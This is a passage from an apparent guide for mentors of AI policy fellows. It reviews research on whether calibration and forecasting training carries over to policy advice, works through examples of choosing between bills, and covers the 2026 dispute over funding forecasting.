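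On engineering questions the share was only 50%, almost the same as among the 29 people who had received no feedback. Babadimas and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, that about half of the gain carried over, because 50% is still higher than the trained group's initial 42%. The comparison with the untrained group is the better test because it allows for any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. But the groups weren't fully comparable, since 72% of the untrained group had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, and the researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the untrained group.

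The advice to widen ranges would have helped just as much on the engineering questions, where everyone was also overconfident. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that the students didn't realise it applied there. People who learn that they are overconfident about trivia may assume the problem is limited to trivia, especially when the next questions are about their own profession. An AI policy adviser who does badly on a geography quiz could easily make the same assumption.

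Practice on several kinds of task may help training carry over to others. Babadimas and colleagues describe experiments in which Adams and Adams trained people on a series of different tasks and found some improvement on an untrained task, though less than on the trained ones.

### Real forecasts

In the Good Judgment Project's randomised tournaments, an hour of training in forecasting improved forecasts of world events. The results show that people can apply what they learned to new questions on many topics, which is what most advisers would want. Because both the training and the test were in forecasting, the results don't show that trivia practice improves forecasts.

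The football tournament run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues comes closer to answering the forum user's question, because the students' training was generic, but it was only a proof of concept. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to trivia practice alone and then scored their forecasts of political or policy events.

### Other reasoning problems

If forecasting skill is part of a broader skill in judgment, good forecasters should also do well on problems that involve no forecasting. Mellers and colleagues tested this with two online surveys, six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Some of the forecasters answered both.

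In one task, people read statements containing verbal probabilities, such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal." They gave their best estimate of the number each phrase meant, and the lowest and highest numbers it could plausibly mean. Mellers and colleagues used the answers to measure two qualities.

- Consistency: the meaning of a phrase such as "likely" should not depend on the event. All three groups were about equally affected by the event. Superforecasters did give narrower ranges for what a phrase could mean. In the first survey, their range for "almost certain" was 20 points wide, against 28 for regular forecasters and 33 for undergraduates.
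- Discrimination: here this means putting more distance between phrases with very different meanings, rather than giving higher probabilities to things that happen. Superforecasters put the most distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain" in both surveys.

Neither result provides much evidence about accuracy. A narrow range for "almost certain" is useful only if other people understand the phrase the same way, and Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that there is little basis for saying how far apart two phrases should be.

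The other tasks tested coherence, and most of them had right answers. The table gives the share of each group that answered correctly.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose evidence that can tell two suspects apart | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turn down a medical test that can't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
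| Probability: cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Probability: die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Probability: breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Probability: cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Probability: HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

In the first problem, people had intercepted a coded message from either a Red or a Blue team and could look up two facts. The message was in the Alpha cipher, and to use that clue they needed to know how often each team used Alpha. Many chose facts that didn't allow that comparison. Choosing at random would have succeeded a third of the time. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance, as could the difference between superforecasters and regular forecasters on the useless medical test.

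Superforecasters had their clearest lead on the five probability problems. In the HIV problem, a test on 1,000 people correctly identifies all 10 who are infected but also gives a positive result for 40 who are not. Only 10 of the 50 positive results are correct, so a new person who tests positive has a 20% chance of being infected. An adviser would reason the same way about a safety test that flags many harmless AI models.

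Among people who got a probability problem wrong, superforecasters were generally as far off as everyone else. Mellers and colleagues infer that more of the superforecasters knew or applied Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Such a rule can be taught directly, without a forecasting tournament.

Coherence, consistency and discrimination were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.20. A combined score on all the tasks correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second.

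None of this shows that training or practice in forecasting improved anyone's reasoning. The project had selected the superforecasters for their accuracy, and whatever made them accurate could also have made them good at the survey. Intelligence may be one such factor, since Mellers and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and forecasting accuracy in the same tournaments. If both follow a bell curve, picking the most accurate 2% of forecasters would produce a group about 0.56 standard deviations above average in intelligence, or roughly 8 IQ points, even without any training.

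The groups also differed in other ways. Superforecasters worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability. The undergraduates were about 17 years younger than the forecasters and had no degrees. The study didn't test whether good judgment can be learned, though Mellers and colleagues end by saying that it can, and they may well be right. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same problems to tournament volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to training or no training.

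Some teaching produces lasting gains on reasoning problems. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed 397 American undergraduates, some in a critical thinking class and the rest in different introductory philosophy classes. The critical thinking class spent a semester on five rules, including two that matter in policy work: not inferring a cause from a correlation alone, and ignoring money or effort that can't be recovered.

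The teachers introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who blames chocolate for acne after eating one candy bar, and got the students to commit to the rule. For the rest of the semester, students met harder cases on unrelated subjects, mixed together so that they had to work out which rule applied. The rule about causes might apply to an exercise programme one week and to capital punishment another. This trains students to recognise when a rule applies, a skill the engineering students may have lacked.

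Students from the class did better on four of the five rules. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The differences were larger than 0.8 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen student from the class would outscore one from the other courses about 71% of the time. The differences lasted at least 16 months, on questions the students hadn't seen before.

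Students were already enrolled in their courses, so the groups could have differed in ways that a test at the start of the semester didn't capture. The later questions tested the same rules the class had taught, so the study is strong evidence that people can remember a rule and use it on a new subject, but it doesn't show that learning one kind of reasoning improves another. It also didn't measure how the students made real decisions.

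### Decisions at work

Critics of bias training have long argued that people correct a bias when a test reminds them of it but forget it in ordinary life. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to remove the reminder. Their study is the strongest evidence for far transfer, but its training addressed confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes), not calibration.

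Graduate business students at HEC Paris signed up to play a computer game advertised as a way to improve their managerial decisions. For 80 to 100 minutes, they played an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour. Between levels, they received explanations of three biases, feedback on how biased their own choices had been, and practice problems.

In one of their ordinary courses, the students also had to solve a business case about a motor-racing team, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They could enter a race and risk expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a large certain cost. The case description made racing look attractive, but anyone who compared two graphs would see that engines almost always failed in weather as cold as it was on race day. The course outline didn't mention the case, different staff ran the game and the course, and nobody told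 the students that the two were connected.

Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had already played the game and 108 had not. The wrong answer was to race, which 72.2% of the untrained students and 58.8% of the trained students chose. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, so the training apparently changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight, though most trained students still got it wrong.

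The original version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes trained students as 29% less likely to race. The journal's current abstract gives 19%, which follows from the two percentages.

Sellier and colleagues didn't assign students to the groups at random. The session a student picked determined whether they trained before the case, and more organised or thoughtful students may have picked earlier sessions. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking (2.44 out of 3, against 2.18), although the game itself might have caused the difference.

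Sellier and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The gap remained after they adjusted for grades, reflective thinking and other differences. It also remained among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, where the trained and untrained students should have been more alike: 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, against 72.7% of the untrained ones. These checks make selection a less likely explanation, but they can't replace random assignment.

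How long the effect lasted is less clear. Of the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and the students who had trained more recently, but the group's 9-point advantage over the untrained students could also be due to chance.

The right choice in the case was also the cautious one, so a game that merely made students more wary would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that training still had an effect after adjusting for confidence. That is a weak check, because a wary person can be very confident about withdrawing from a race. The students' written reasons don't rule out this explanation either. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07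 for untrained students, but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it or pay more attention to temperature. A better test would add a second case in which the data favoured the bold option.

No replication or re-analysis of the experiment appears to have been published. A randomised repeat would need about 390 students for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the same size.

Even a successful replication would leave the effect on real work uncertain. The students made a single decision about an imaginary racing team, with all the relevant evidence in front of them. A policy adviser has to find the evidence. Colleagues, deadlines and the minister's preferences also affect what the adviser recommends.

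*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed research on whether bias training lasts and carries over to other tasks. Of the 52 studies screened, only 12 had adequately measured effects at least two weeks after training, and only one of those had adequately tested transfer to different tasks and contexts. The evidence is thin because researchers have seldom tested for transfer, not because they have repeatedly tested for it and failed to find it.

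Recent trials leave open whether calibration training carries over to untrained tasks. Martin and Mandel's experiments and Friedman's study of national security officials, both published in 2025, tested people on the kind of question they had trained on or received advice about. The 2026 critical thinking study adds good evidence that the effects of training can last, but no trial appears to have followed people from calibration training into their jobs.

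### Caution or a better sense of what one knows

Whether calibration training is likely to help with policy work depends partly on what it teaches. It might give people a habit of lowering their confidence, or it might help them judge how much they know about each question. Either would improve scores on a hard quiz, but the two would affect an adviser's work differently.

| In the adviser's work | A habit of caution | A better sense of what one knows |
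|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, such as committee votes | Confidence falls, even if it was already too low | Confidence stays high, or rises |
| Unfamiliar questions, such as a law's economic effects | Confidence falls | Confidence falls further |
| Research time | No change | More goes to the questions the adviser knows least about |
| Memos | "May" and "could" appear everywhere | Firm claims stand beside clearly marked guesses |

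Most of the evidence is reason for caution about assuming that training carries over to untrained tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained group was no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people, and Kelly and Mandel found that analysts' gains on one answer format were uncorrelated with their gains on another.

Stone and Opel tested the two skills separately, using judgments about art history. Some people received feedback on their own errors, which reduced their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Others were taught about the art, which improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident. An adviser who spends a month reading about AI law may likewise get better at telling bills that are likely to pass from those that aren't, but become too sure of those judgments.

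Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, suspected that successful training methods work by hinting that people should lower their probabilities, so they looked for a method that gave no such hint. In their first experiment, 175 people answered 50 questions, sorted them into piles by how sure they felt, and only then gave each pile a probability. Sorting should have helped if people had a good sense of what they knew and merely had trouble putting numbers on it. But those who sorted were overconfident by 11 to 14 points, about the same as people who had written down probabilities directly, and were still wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be certain.

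Some evidence suggests that people can have a better sense of what they know. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up, the people who knew the research had a sensitivity to difficulty of 0.60, twice that of the trained group. But there were only eight of them, they knew more of the answers, and nobody had measured their sensitivity before they studied the subject. All eight were underconfident.

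A habit of caution doesn't always carry over to new subjects either. The engineers in Babadimas and colleagues' study apparently stopped being cautious when the questions turned to engineering. But the same paper describes an experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose in which training on general knowledge made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories, though no better at telling accurate memories from mistaken ones.

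If training made advisers more cautious on untrained tasks too, it would improve the forecasts of overconfident advisers but worsen those of advisers who already hedge. Suppose a minister will start drafting regulations only if a bill has at least a 75% chance of passing. If an adviser who would justifiably have said 80% before training now says 70%, the minister won't start drafting.

### How far the evidence reaches

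The evidence that trivia-based calibration training carries over is solid only for new trivia of similar difficulty, and even there some kinds of feedback have failed. Gains shrink or disappear when the subject or the answer format changes. Forecasting training improves real forecasts, but randomised trials have gone no further than that. People do better on other reasoning problems when taught the relevant rules, but nobody has shown that calibration training has the same effect. For decisions at work, the best evidence is one unreplicated classroom study of a different kind of training.

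## Whether better forecasts make better policy decisions

An adviser's forecasts could improve without the advice improving. How likely that is depends on how much of policy judgment is forecasting. In online debates, people's estimates of that share have ranged from about 1% to nearly all of it.

### Is judgment mostly prediction?

Linch (2020) asked *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. A commenter, weeatquince, answered that forecasting might be about 1% of good judgment and listed nearly 40 other parts. Linch replied that about 15 of these, such as knowing whom to trust and understanding statistics, belonged to forecasting, so much of the disagreement was about what "forecasting" means. Linch didn't count the other parts as forecasting, including setting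 the agenda, designing solutions and weighing pros and cons.

In a discussion of an essay by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, one commenter argued that, apart from basic values, good judgment consists entirely of skill at prediction. If actions are good or bad only because of their consequences, then of two people with the same values, the one who predicts consequences better will choose better. On this view, even choosing which problem to work on is a prediction. An adviser who spends the year on chip exports instead of incident reporting is predicting that the work on chips will do more good.

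The best argument on the other side is that people can't predict the results of an option until somebody has thought of it. Perfect forecasts for two bills won't produce a third. Another contributor to Linch's thread distinguished prediction from weighing tradeoffs, and Linch agreed. Linch described good judgment as forming a good enough picture of the world and then making good decisions with it. Forecasting directly helps only with the picture, and only partly, since someone can have the world's best Brier score on questions that don't matter.

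The commenter who equated judgment with prediction conceded that the most important prediction is the difference between the chosen action and the best alternative, and that nobody can check this the way they can check whether a bill passed. Both sides could therefore be right, since judgment may be mostly prediction in a broad sense while the forecasts people can score are a small part of it.

Todd takes a middle position in the 80,000 Hours essay *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*. The essay defines judgment as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions", so judgment and forecasting partly overlap by definition. Todd accepts that forecasting doesn't cover choosing the right questions, but expects people who get better at forecasting to get better at judgment in general.

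When a reader objected that cognitive skills often don't transfer, Todd replied that forecasting is a component of judgment, so practising it improves judgment directly. His answer is reasonable for decisions that depend on a forecast, but many decisions do not depend on one.

### Two bills

Suppose a legislator can introduce only one of two AI bills and asks an adviser which to choose. On the legislator's scale of public benefit, the ambitious bill would be worth 10 if it passed, the narrow bill would be worth 3, and a bill that fails is worth 0. The narrow bill has a 60% chance of passing, so its expected value is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

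The ambitious bill is the better choice if its chance of passing, multiplied by 10, is more than 1.8. The threshold is therefore 18%.

| Chance that the ambitious bill passes | Expected value if it is worth 10 | Better choice | Expected value if it is worth 5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.50 | Ambitious | 1.75 | Narrow |
| 25% | 2.50 | Ambitious | 1.25 | Narrow |
| 12% | 1.20 | Narrow | 0.60 | Narrow |

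Suppose a week of research lowers the adviser's forecast from 35% to 25%. If the bill is worth 10, the recommendation stays the same. If the forecast had fallen to 12%, the adviser would have switched to the narrow bill.

The Brier score doesn't show which errors matter for the decision. If the true chance is 25%, forecasting 35% worsens the expected score by 0.10², or 0.010. If the true chance is 12%, forecasting 25% worsens it by 0.13², or about 0.017. The penalties are fairly similar, but only the second error harms the decision. It leads the legislator to introduce a bill with an expected value of 1.2 instead of one with 1.8, losing a third of the available benefit.

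Errors close to the threshold easily reverse the choice but do little harm. If the true chance is 19% and the adviser says 17%, the legislator picks the narrow bill and loses only 0.1. The most harmful errors are large ones that put the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold.

Calibration therefore matters most to an adviser whose errors are large and consistent. If events the adviser gives a 25% chance happen only 12% of the time, the adviser will recommend the wrong bill every time this choice comes up. A long enough prediction log would let the adviser spot and correct the error.

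Small corrections to forecasts seldom change a decision. In the Good Judgment Project, training reduced the overconfidence of people working alone by 2.3 percentage points. If an adviser's forecasts were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, moving each by 2.3 points would move about one in 43 across a given threshold for acting. The security officials in Friedman's survey were severely overconfident, so they had much more to gain from correction.

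A bill's value can matter as much as its chances. If the ambitious bill is really worth 5, the threshold doubles to 36%, and even an adviser who forecasts 35% should recommend the narrow one. Two advisers could easily disagree by a factor of two about a law's value, and their Brier scores would not show who was right. One may count only the accidents the law prevents, while the other also counts the example it sets for other countries.

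The figure in "worth 10" is partly a forecast, because it depends on how many firms will comply and how many accidents the law will prevent. Only the importance of each accident is purely a matter of values. But forecasts of what a law will achieve are much harder to check than forecasts of whether it will pass.

The example also shows the value of finding another option. Suppose the adviser drafts a compromise bill worth 6 with a 45% chance of passing. Its expected value is 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the narrow bill and 2.5 for the ambitious bill at a 25% chance. A week spent drafting the compromise would have gained the legislator 0.2, while the week of research that lowered the forecast from 35% to 25% gained nothing.

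### Forecasting an event and forecasting an effect

In the example, a bill can pass only if the legislator introduces it. An adviser choosing which of two existing bills to campaign for has a different problem, because either could pass without the campaign. Suppose a campaign would raise the ambitious bill's chance of passing from 10% to 14%, or the narrow bill's from 55% to 60%.

- Campaigning for the ambitious bill adds 0.04 × 10 = 0.40.
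- Campaigning for the narrow bill adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

The adviser should campaign for the ambitious bill, even though its chance of passing stays below the 18% threshold. Someone who looked only at each bill's chance of passing would choose wrongly, however accurate the forecasts were.

Conditional forecasts don't solve this problem by themselves. Suppose an adviser wants to know whether a reporting law makes it more likely that at least 20 AI incidents become public in a year. A major AI scandal would make the government more likely to pass the law and also lead journalists to uncover more incidents. The adviser thinks there is a 50% chance of a scandal before the government decides.

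| | Chance that the government passes the law | Chance of 20 public incidents with the law | Chance without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| No scandal | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The law adds 10 percentage points whether or not there is a scandal. But if the government passes the law, there is an 80% chance that a scandal came first, so the correct conditional forecast is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If the government doesn't pass the law, that chance is only 20%, and the correct forecast is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

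The gap between the two forecasts is 34 points, more than three times the law's effect, so a minister who took the gap as the law's benefit would be badly misled even though both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The adviser can estimate the effect more accurately by asking what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed, because the toss would break the law's link with the scandal. The adviser can also make separate forecasts for worlds with and without a scandal, as in the table.

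Even experts on behaviour can predict an outcome well but get an effect wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave supposedly lost wallets to strangers and recorded how many the strangers returned. Economists forecast the results.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Wallets returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
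| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for wallets with $94 exactly. But they expected that putting $94 in an empty wallet would lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27.

### How well people predict policy trials

The economists' error was visible because the experiment included wallets with and without money. Policy trials make the same kind of comparison by giving a programme to some randomly chosen people and not to others. These trials are the best available test of whether experts can forecast what a policy will do.

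DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, examined trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how governments communicate, such as rewording a letter. 237 behavioural scientists each estimated the effects of 14 trials from a set of 126. The average nudge increased the behaviour it aimed at by 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase over the rate without the nudge. Most forecasters expected larger effects, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated.

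Academic journals had reported much larger effects than the nudge units found. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials. People who run nudges see the failures that journals often leave out. This could explain why the practitioners forecast so well, though the comparison doesn't prove it. Advisers on AI policy may also see too few failures if they learn mostly from famous laws.

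*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the largest collection of such forecasts, 53,298 for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did somewhat better than other people, but experts in a project's field did no better than academics from elsewhere. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

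Overestimating effects does less damage to a choice between two bills than to a decision about whether a bill is worth its cost. If an adviser estimates both bills at twice their true value, the ambitious one still needs an 18% chance to be the better choice. But if enforcing a law would cost 4 and its benefits are 3, an adviser who thinks the benefits are 6 will support a law that does net harm. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts of effects and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

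A group can be much better than an individual at choosing between two policies. In trials from countries including Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, individual experts identified the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time, and ten experts were enough for most of the improvement. Drawing on 104 papers, Evans and colleagues are more cautious. They found that some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing at policy choice, but describe performance on certain tasks as weak to moderate.

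Forecasts about AI policy may be less accurate than these results suggest. The forecasters usually knew exactly what the programme was and how researchers would measure the result. An adviser forecasting the effects of a licensing regime for AI developers has to guess how regulators will interpret the law, how companies will respond and how the technology will change. There will also be no randomised trial to check the forecast against.

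Evidence doesn't always correct optimism. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, academics and policy practitioners were too hopeful about a trial's results, and many remained too hopeful after learning that a pilot had found no effect. Only those who didn't claim expertise in the subject revised their forecasts as expected.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about development programmes than researchers did, though they said they knew less about them. When participants saw results from real evaluations, they responded more to good news than to bad and paid little attention to how uncertain the results were. An adviser who gives a minister an accurate range for a policy's effect can't assume that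 the minister will use the range.

### What officials do with the numbers

Decision-makers can also respond too weakly to numbers they believe. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences reports an experiment in which policymakers judged the value of government programmes. When a programme's impact doubled, they valued it only 33% more. A legislator who reacted the same way and valued one bill at 10 would value a bill that did twice as much good at 13.3 instead of 20.

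Policymakers were more responsive to a programme's impact when they saw two programmes side by side, or when they saw a single figure combining several features of the impact. With these aids, doubling the impact raised their valuation of a programme by about 53%. An adviser might therefore improve a decision more by putting two bills in one table than by refining the forecast for either.

Officials also make different choices when a forecast uses numbers instead of words. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers at the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, or the naval equivalent. Critics had warned that numerical probabilities create an illusion of rigour, which could make officials too willing to act.

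In one experiment, 199 of the officials read about a plan to rescue three American aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. Half the versions said it was "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected location and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. The others gave the chances as 65% and 80%. Officials rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

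| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Numbers made officials more cautious, the opposite of what the critics had predicted. One possible reason is that people can multiply numerical probabilities but not phrases like "likely" and "very likely". The chance of bringing the hostages home is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%, so the raid is only slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, and in the scenario ISIS would almost certainly execute the hostages if it failed.

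Another possibility is that the numbers described a riskier raid than the words did. For the chance of harming civilians, the researchers translated "unlikely" as 35%. An earlier synthesis of surveys by Mosteller and Youtz found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The officials saw the seven possible phrases on a scale, but some may still have read "unlikely" in its everyday sense.

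The effect was also less consistent than it looks in the table. Another 208 officials read about a rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. Overall, numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting, and the only clear difference was again in the neutral version of the rescue. Members of the public who took the same survey were more cautious overall when given numbers.

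Because the raid was fictional, the experiment can't show which group made the better decision. Friedman and colleagues point out that caution isn't always right, since officials sometimes have to act on incomplete information.

When the officials made their own estimates, those who used numbers were less accurate than those who used words. The same 208 officials judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some used percentages and others chose from the seven phrases. The researchers converted all the answers to a common scale to compare them. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse because they chose extreme values more often. Their answers were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words.

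Other ways of converting words into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters. Without the worst quarter of forecasters, it was 5%, and among the better half it was too small to distinguish from chance. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct the problem, and on balance they favour numbers. Advisers who start giving ministers percentages therefore have a particular reason to check their calibration first.

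### The argument over results

None of these experiments shows whether organisations that pay for forecasts make better decisions. The question became a funding dispute in 2026, when Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, called on effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. Abramovitch estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it and argued that this should have been enough to produce tangible results by then.

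Abramovitch's main complaint was that forecasting is a solution in search of a problem. Funders had paid for platforms, tools and tournaments, assuming that better decisions would follow. Abramovitch argued that if forecasts were as useful as their supporters believed, more of the money would have gone to teams answering important questions. People working on other causes could point to hens freed from cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI laws passed or nearly passed, but Abramovitch saw little evidence that forecasts had improved decisions.

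Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, shared many of these concerns but was more positive about the results. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities and had advised senior American national security officials, but that it could not give many details because of confidentiality.

The clearest public example is Coefficient Giving's grant programme for better AI benchmarks. Rosenberg says findings from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired the programme, and the funder's public description of it cites the tournament. Forecasters in the tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg also lists citations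 in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND reports, and presentations to bodies such as the US Congressional Budget Office.

A citation shows only that somebody read the forecast or found it convenient to cite. The benchmark programme is better evidence, since a named funder made a particular decision partly because of forecasting research. To improve policy, the new benchmarks would still have to change what companies or governments do.

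Critics in the discussion also argued that influence can be harmful. One thought that AI companies would probably have written the same policies without the institute's help. The critic also considered the tournament superforecasters' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI far too low, and worried that the institute's advice might have made company policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and subject experts tended to agree. Their agreement makes the advice less likely to have departed from expert opinion, but doesn't show that it was right.

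Rosenberg suggested comparing the institute with think tanks and with research groups that publish data, whose influence is also hard to measure. Rosenberg also argued that it is reasonable to spend a small fraction of the billions of dollars going into AI policy on clearer forecasts. As a rough guide, $100 million spent on forecasting would pay for itself if it made $10 billion of other spending 1% more effective. The weakness of this argument is that nobody has measured the 1%. Another participant was sceptical of any case that multiplies a small percentage by a large number, because people estimate small percentages badly.

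Both sides had interests in the outcome. Rosenberg runs an institute that depends on this kind of funding and said so at the start. Abramovitch pointed out that a successful forecaster would gain status if forecasting proved useful, so the criticism went against the critic's own interest.

A randomised trial that gave forecasts to some decision-makers and not to others could help settle whether forecasts improve policy decisions. A researcher connected with the platform that supplied DellaVigna and Vivalt's data knew of no such trial, but was working on one. Evans and colleagues also report limited evidence on the effects of collecting forecasts.

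Coefficient Giving had already begun to close its Forecasting Fund. It had invited proposals for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning, and planned to spend about $8 million to $10 million on them. On 25 February 2026, an update to its *Request for Proposals* announced that the fund was winding down and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure, so the closure isn't good evidence that the funder accepted Abramovitch's argument. The continuing grants suggest that it still sees some value in forecasts about AI.

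The request for proposals also explains why an accurate forecast may be of little use. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to act differently, even though the election matters a lot. Coefficient Giving considered conditional forecasts more useful, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax. Rosenberg agrees that decision-makers often find conditional forecasts the most helpful, but says that fitting them to decision-makers' needs is one of the field's unsolved problems.

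### Forecasts for others and practice for oneself

The funding debate was mostly about producing forecasts for other people to use, whereas an adviser who keeps a prediction log usually wants to improve their own judgment. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the other.

| | Producing forecasts for others | Practising to improve one's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Who should benefit | The person making the decision | The forecaster, and later the people they advise |
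| What has to happen | The forecast arrives in time and changes the decision for the better | The forecaster's habits carry over to their recommendations |
| Main cost | Staff, platforms and paid experts | The forecaster's time |
| Best evidence so far | A few documented uses, and good group predictions of policy trials | Better forecasts after training, in randomised tournaments |
| Main gap | No trial showing better decisions | No trial showing better policy advice |

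Abramovitch's case against large grants doesn't show that an hour of calibration training is a waste of time, because a forecasting platform could teach its users to start from base rates even if it didn't influence any government. Rosenberg's examples of influence also don't show that an adviser should take up forecasting, since a minister could benefit from a panel's forecast even if making it didn't turn anyone on the panel into a better adviser.

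Rosenberg thinks AI could soon make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and Coefficient Giving wrote in a request for proposals that it expected AI systems to match or beat the best human forecasters soon. If they are right, an adviser would have less reason to spend a week working out whether a bill has a 35% or 25% chance of passing. The adviser would still have to decide what the bill is worth, think of a compromise and notice when a conditional forecast doesn't measure a law's effect. Forecasting practice trains those skills only indirectly, if at all.

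Abramovitch warns that forecasting is an enjoyable game that can feel like useful work, and the warning applies to practice as well as to grants. Abramovitch gives the example of someone correcting a market on an AI question from 57% to 53%. That correction would not change an adviser's recommendation between the two bills, because both figures are above the 18% threshold.

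## How a mentor can use these tools

A mentor should set the hours for forecasting practice before a fellowship starts, so that it doesn't crowd out policy work. The plan below suits a full-time fellow with twelve weeks to finish an AI governance project. It takes 26.5 of the fellow's 480 hours, or about 5.5%.

| Part | Weeks | Fellow's hours | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration session, including an hour on comparison classes and updating | 1 | 2.5 | Randomised trials for the hour of instruction, mixed results for quizzes |
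| Three or four logged forecasts a week | 1 to 10 | 10 | Tournaments in which trained people kept forecasting and seeing scores. The weekly number is a guess |
| Fortnightly group review | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 4.5 | Randomised trials of teams, though much larger ones |
| Predicting objections to three drafts | 3, 6, 9 | 1.5 | No trial |
| Forecasting a past policy episode | 5 | 3 | No trial |
| Repeat calibration session | 7 | 1 | Useful for measuring change, not for causing it |
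| Predicting an official's response | 8 | 1 | No trial |
| Probabilities in the final memo | 11 and 12 | 3 | Practitioners' advice, and the practice of funders such as Open Philanthropy |

The fellow should pick questions that close by week 12 and stop adding new ones after week 10. Most should come from the fellow's own project, with one a week from a public platform. Metaculus (2026) offers newcomers a new set of topical questions each week in its autumn tournament, which runs until 1 January 2027.

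A short checklist keeps each forecast to about a quarter of an hour. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* contains the instructions that Metaculus gives to the AI models it tests, and they work just as well for a person. Before giving a number, the forecaster writes down:

- how much time is left
- what will happen if nothing changes
- a way the answer could turn out to be no
- a way it could turn out to be yes.

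The instructions also tell the model to lean towards the status quo. In that tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions settled as no.

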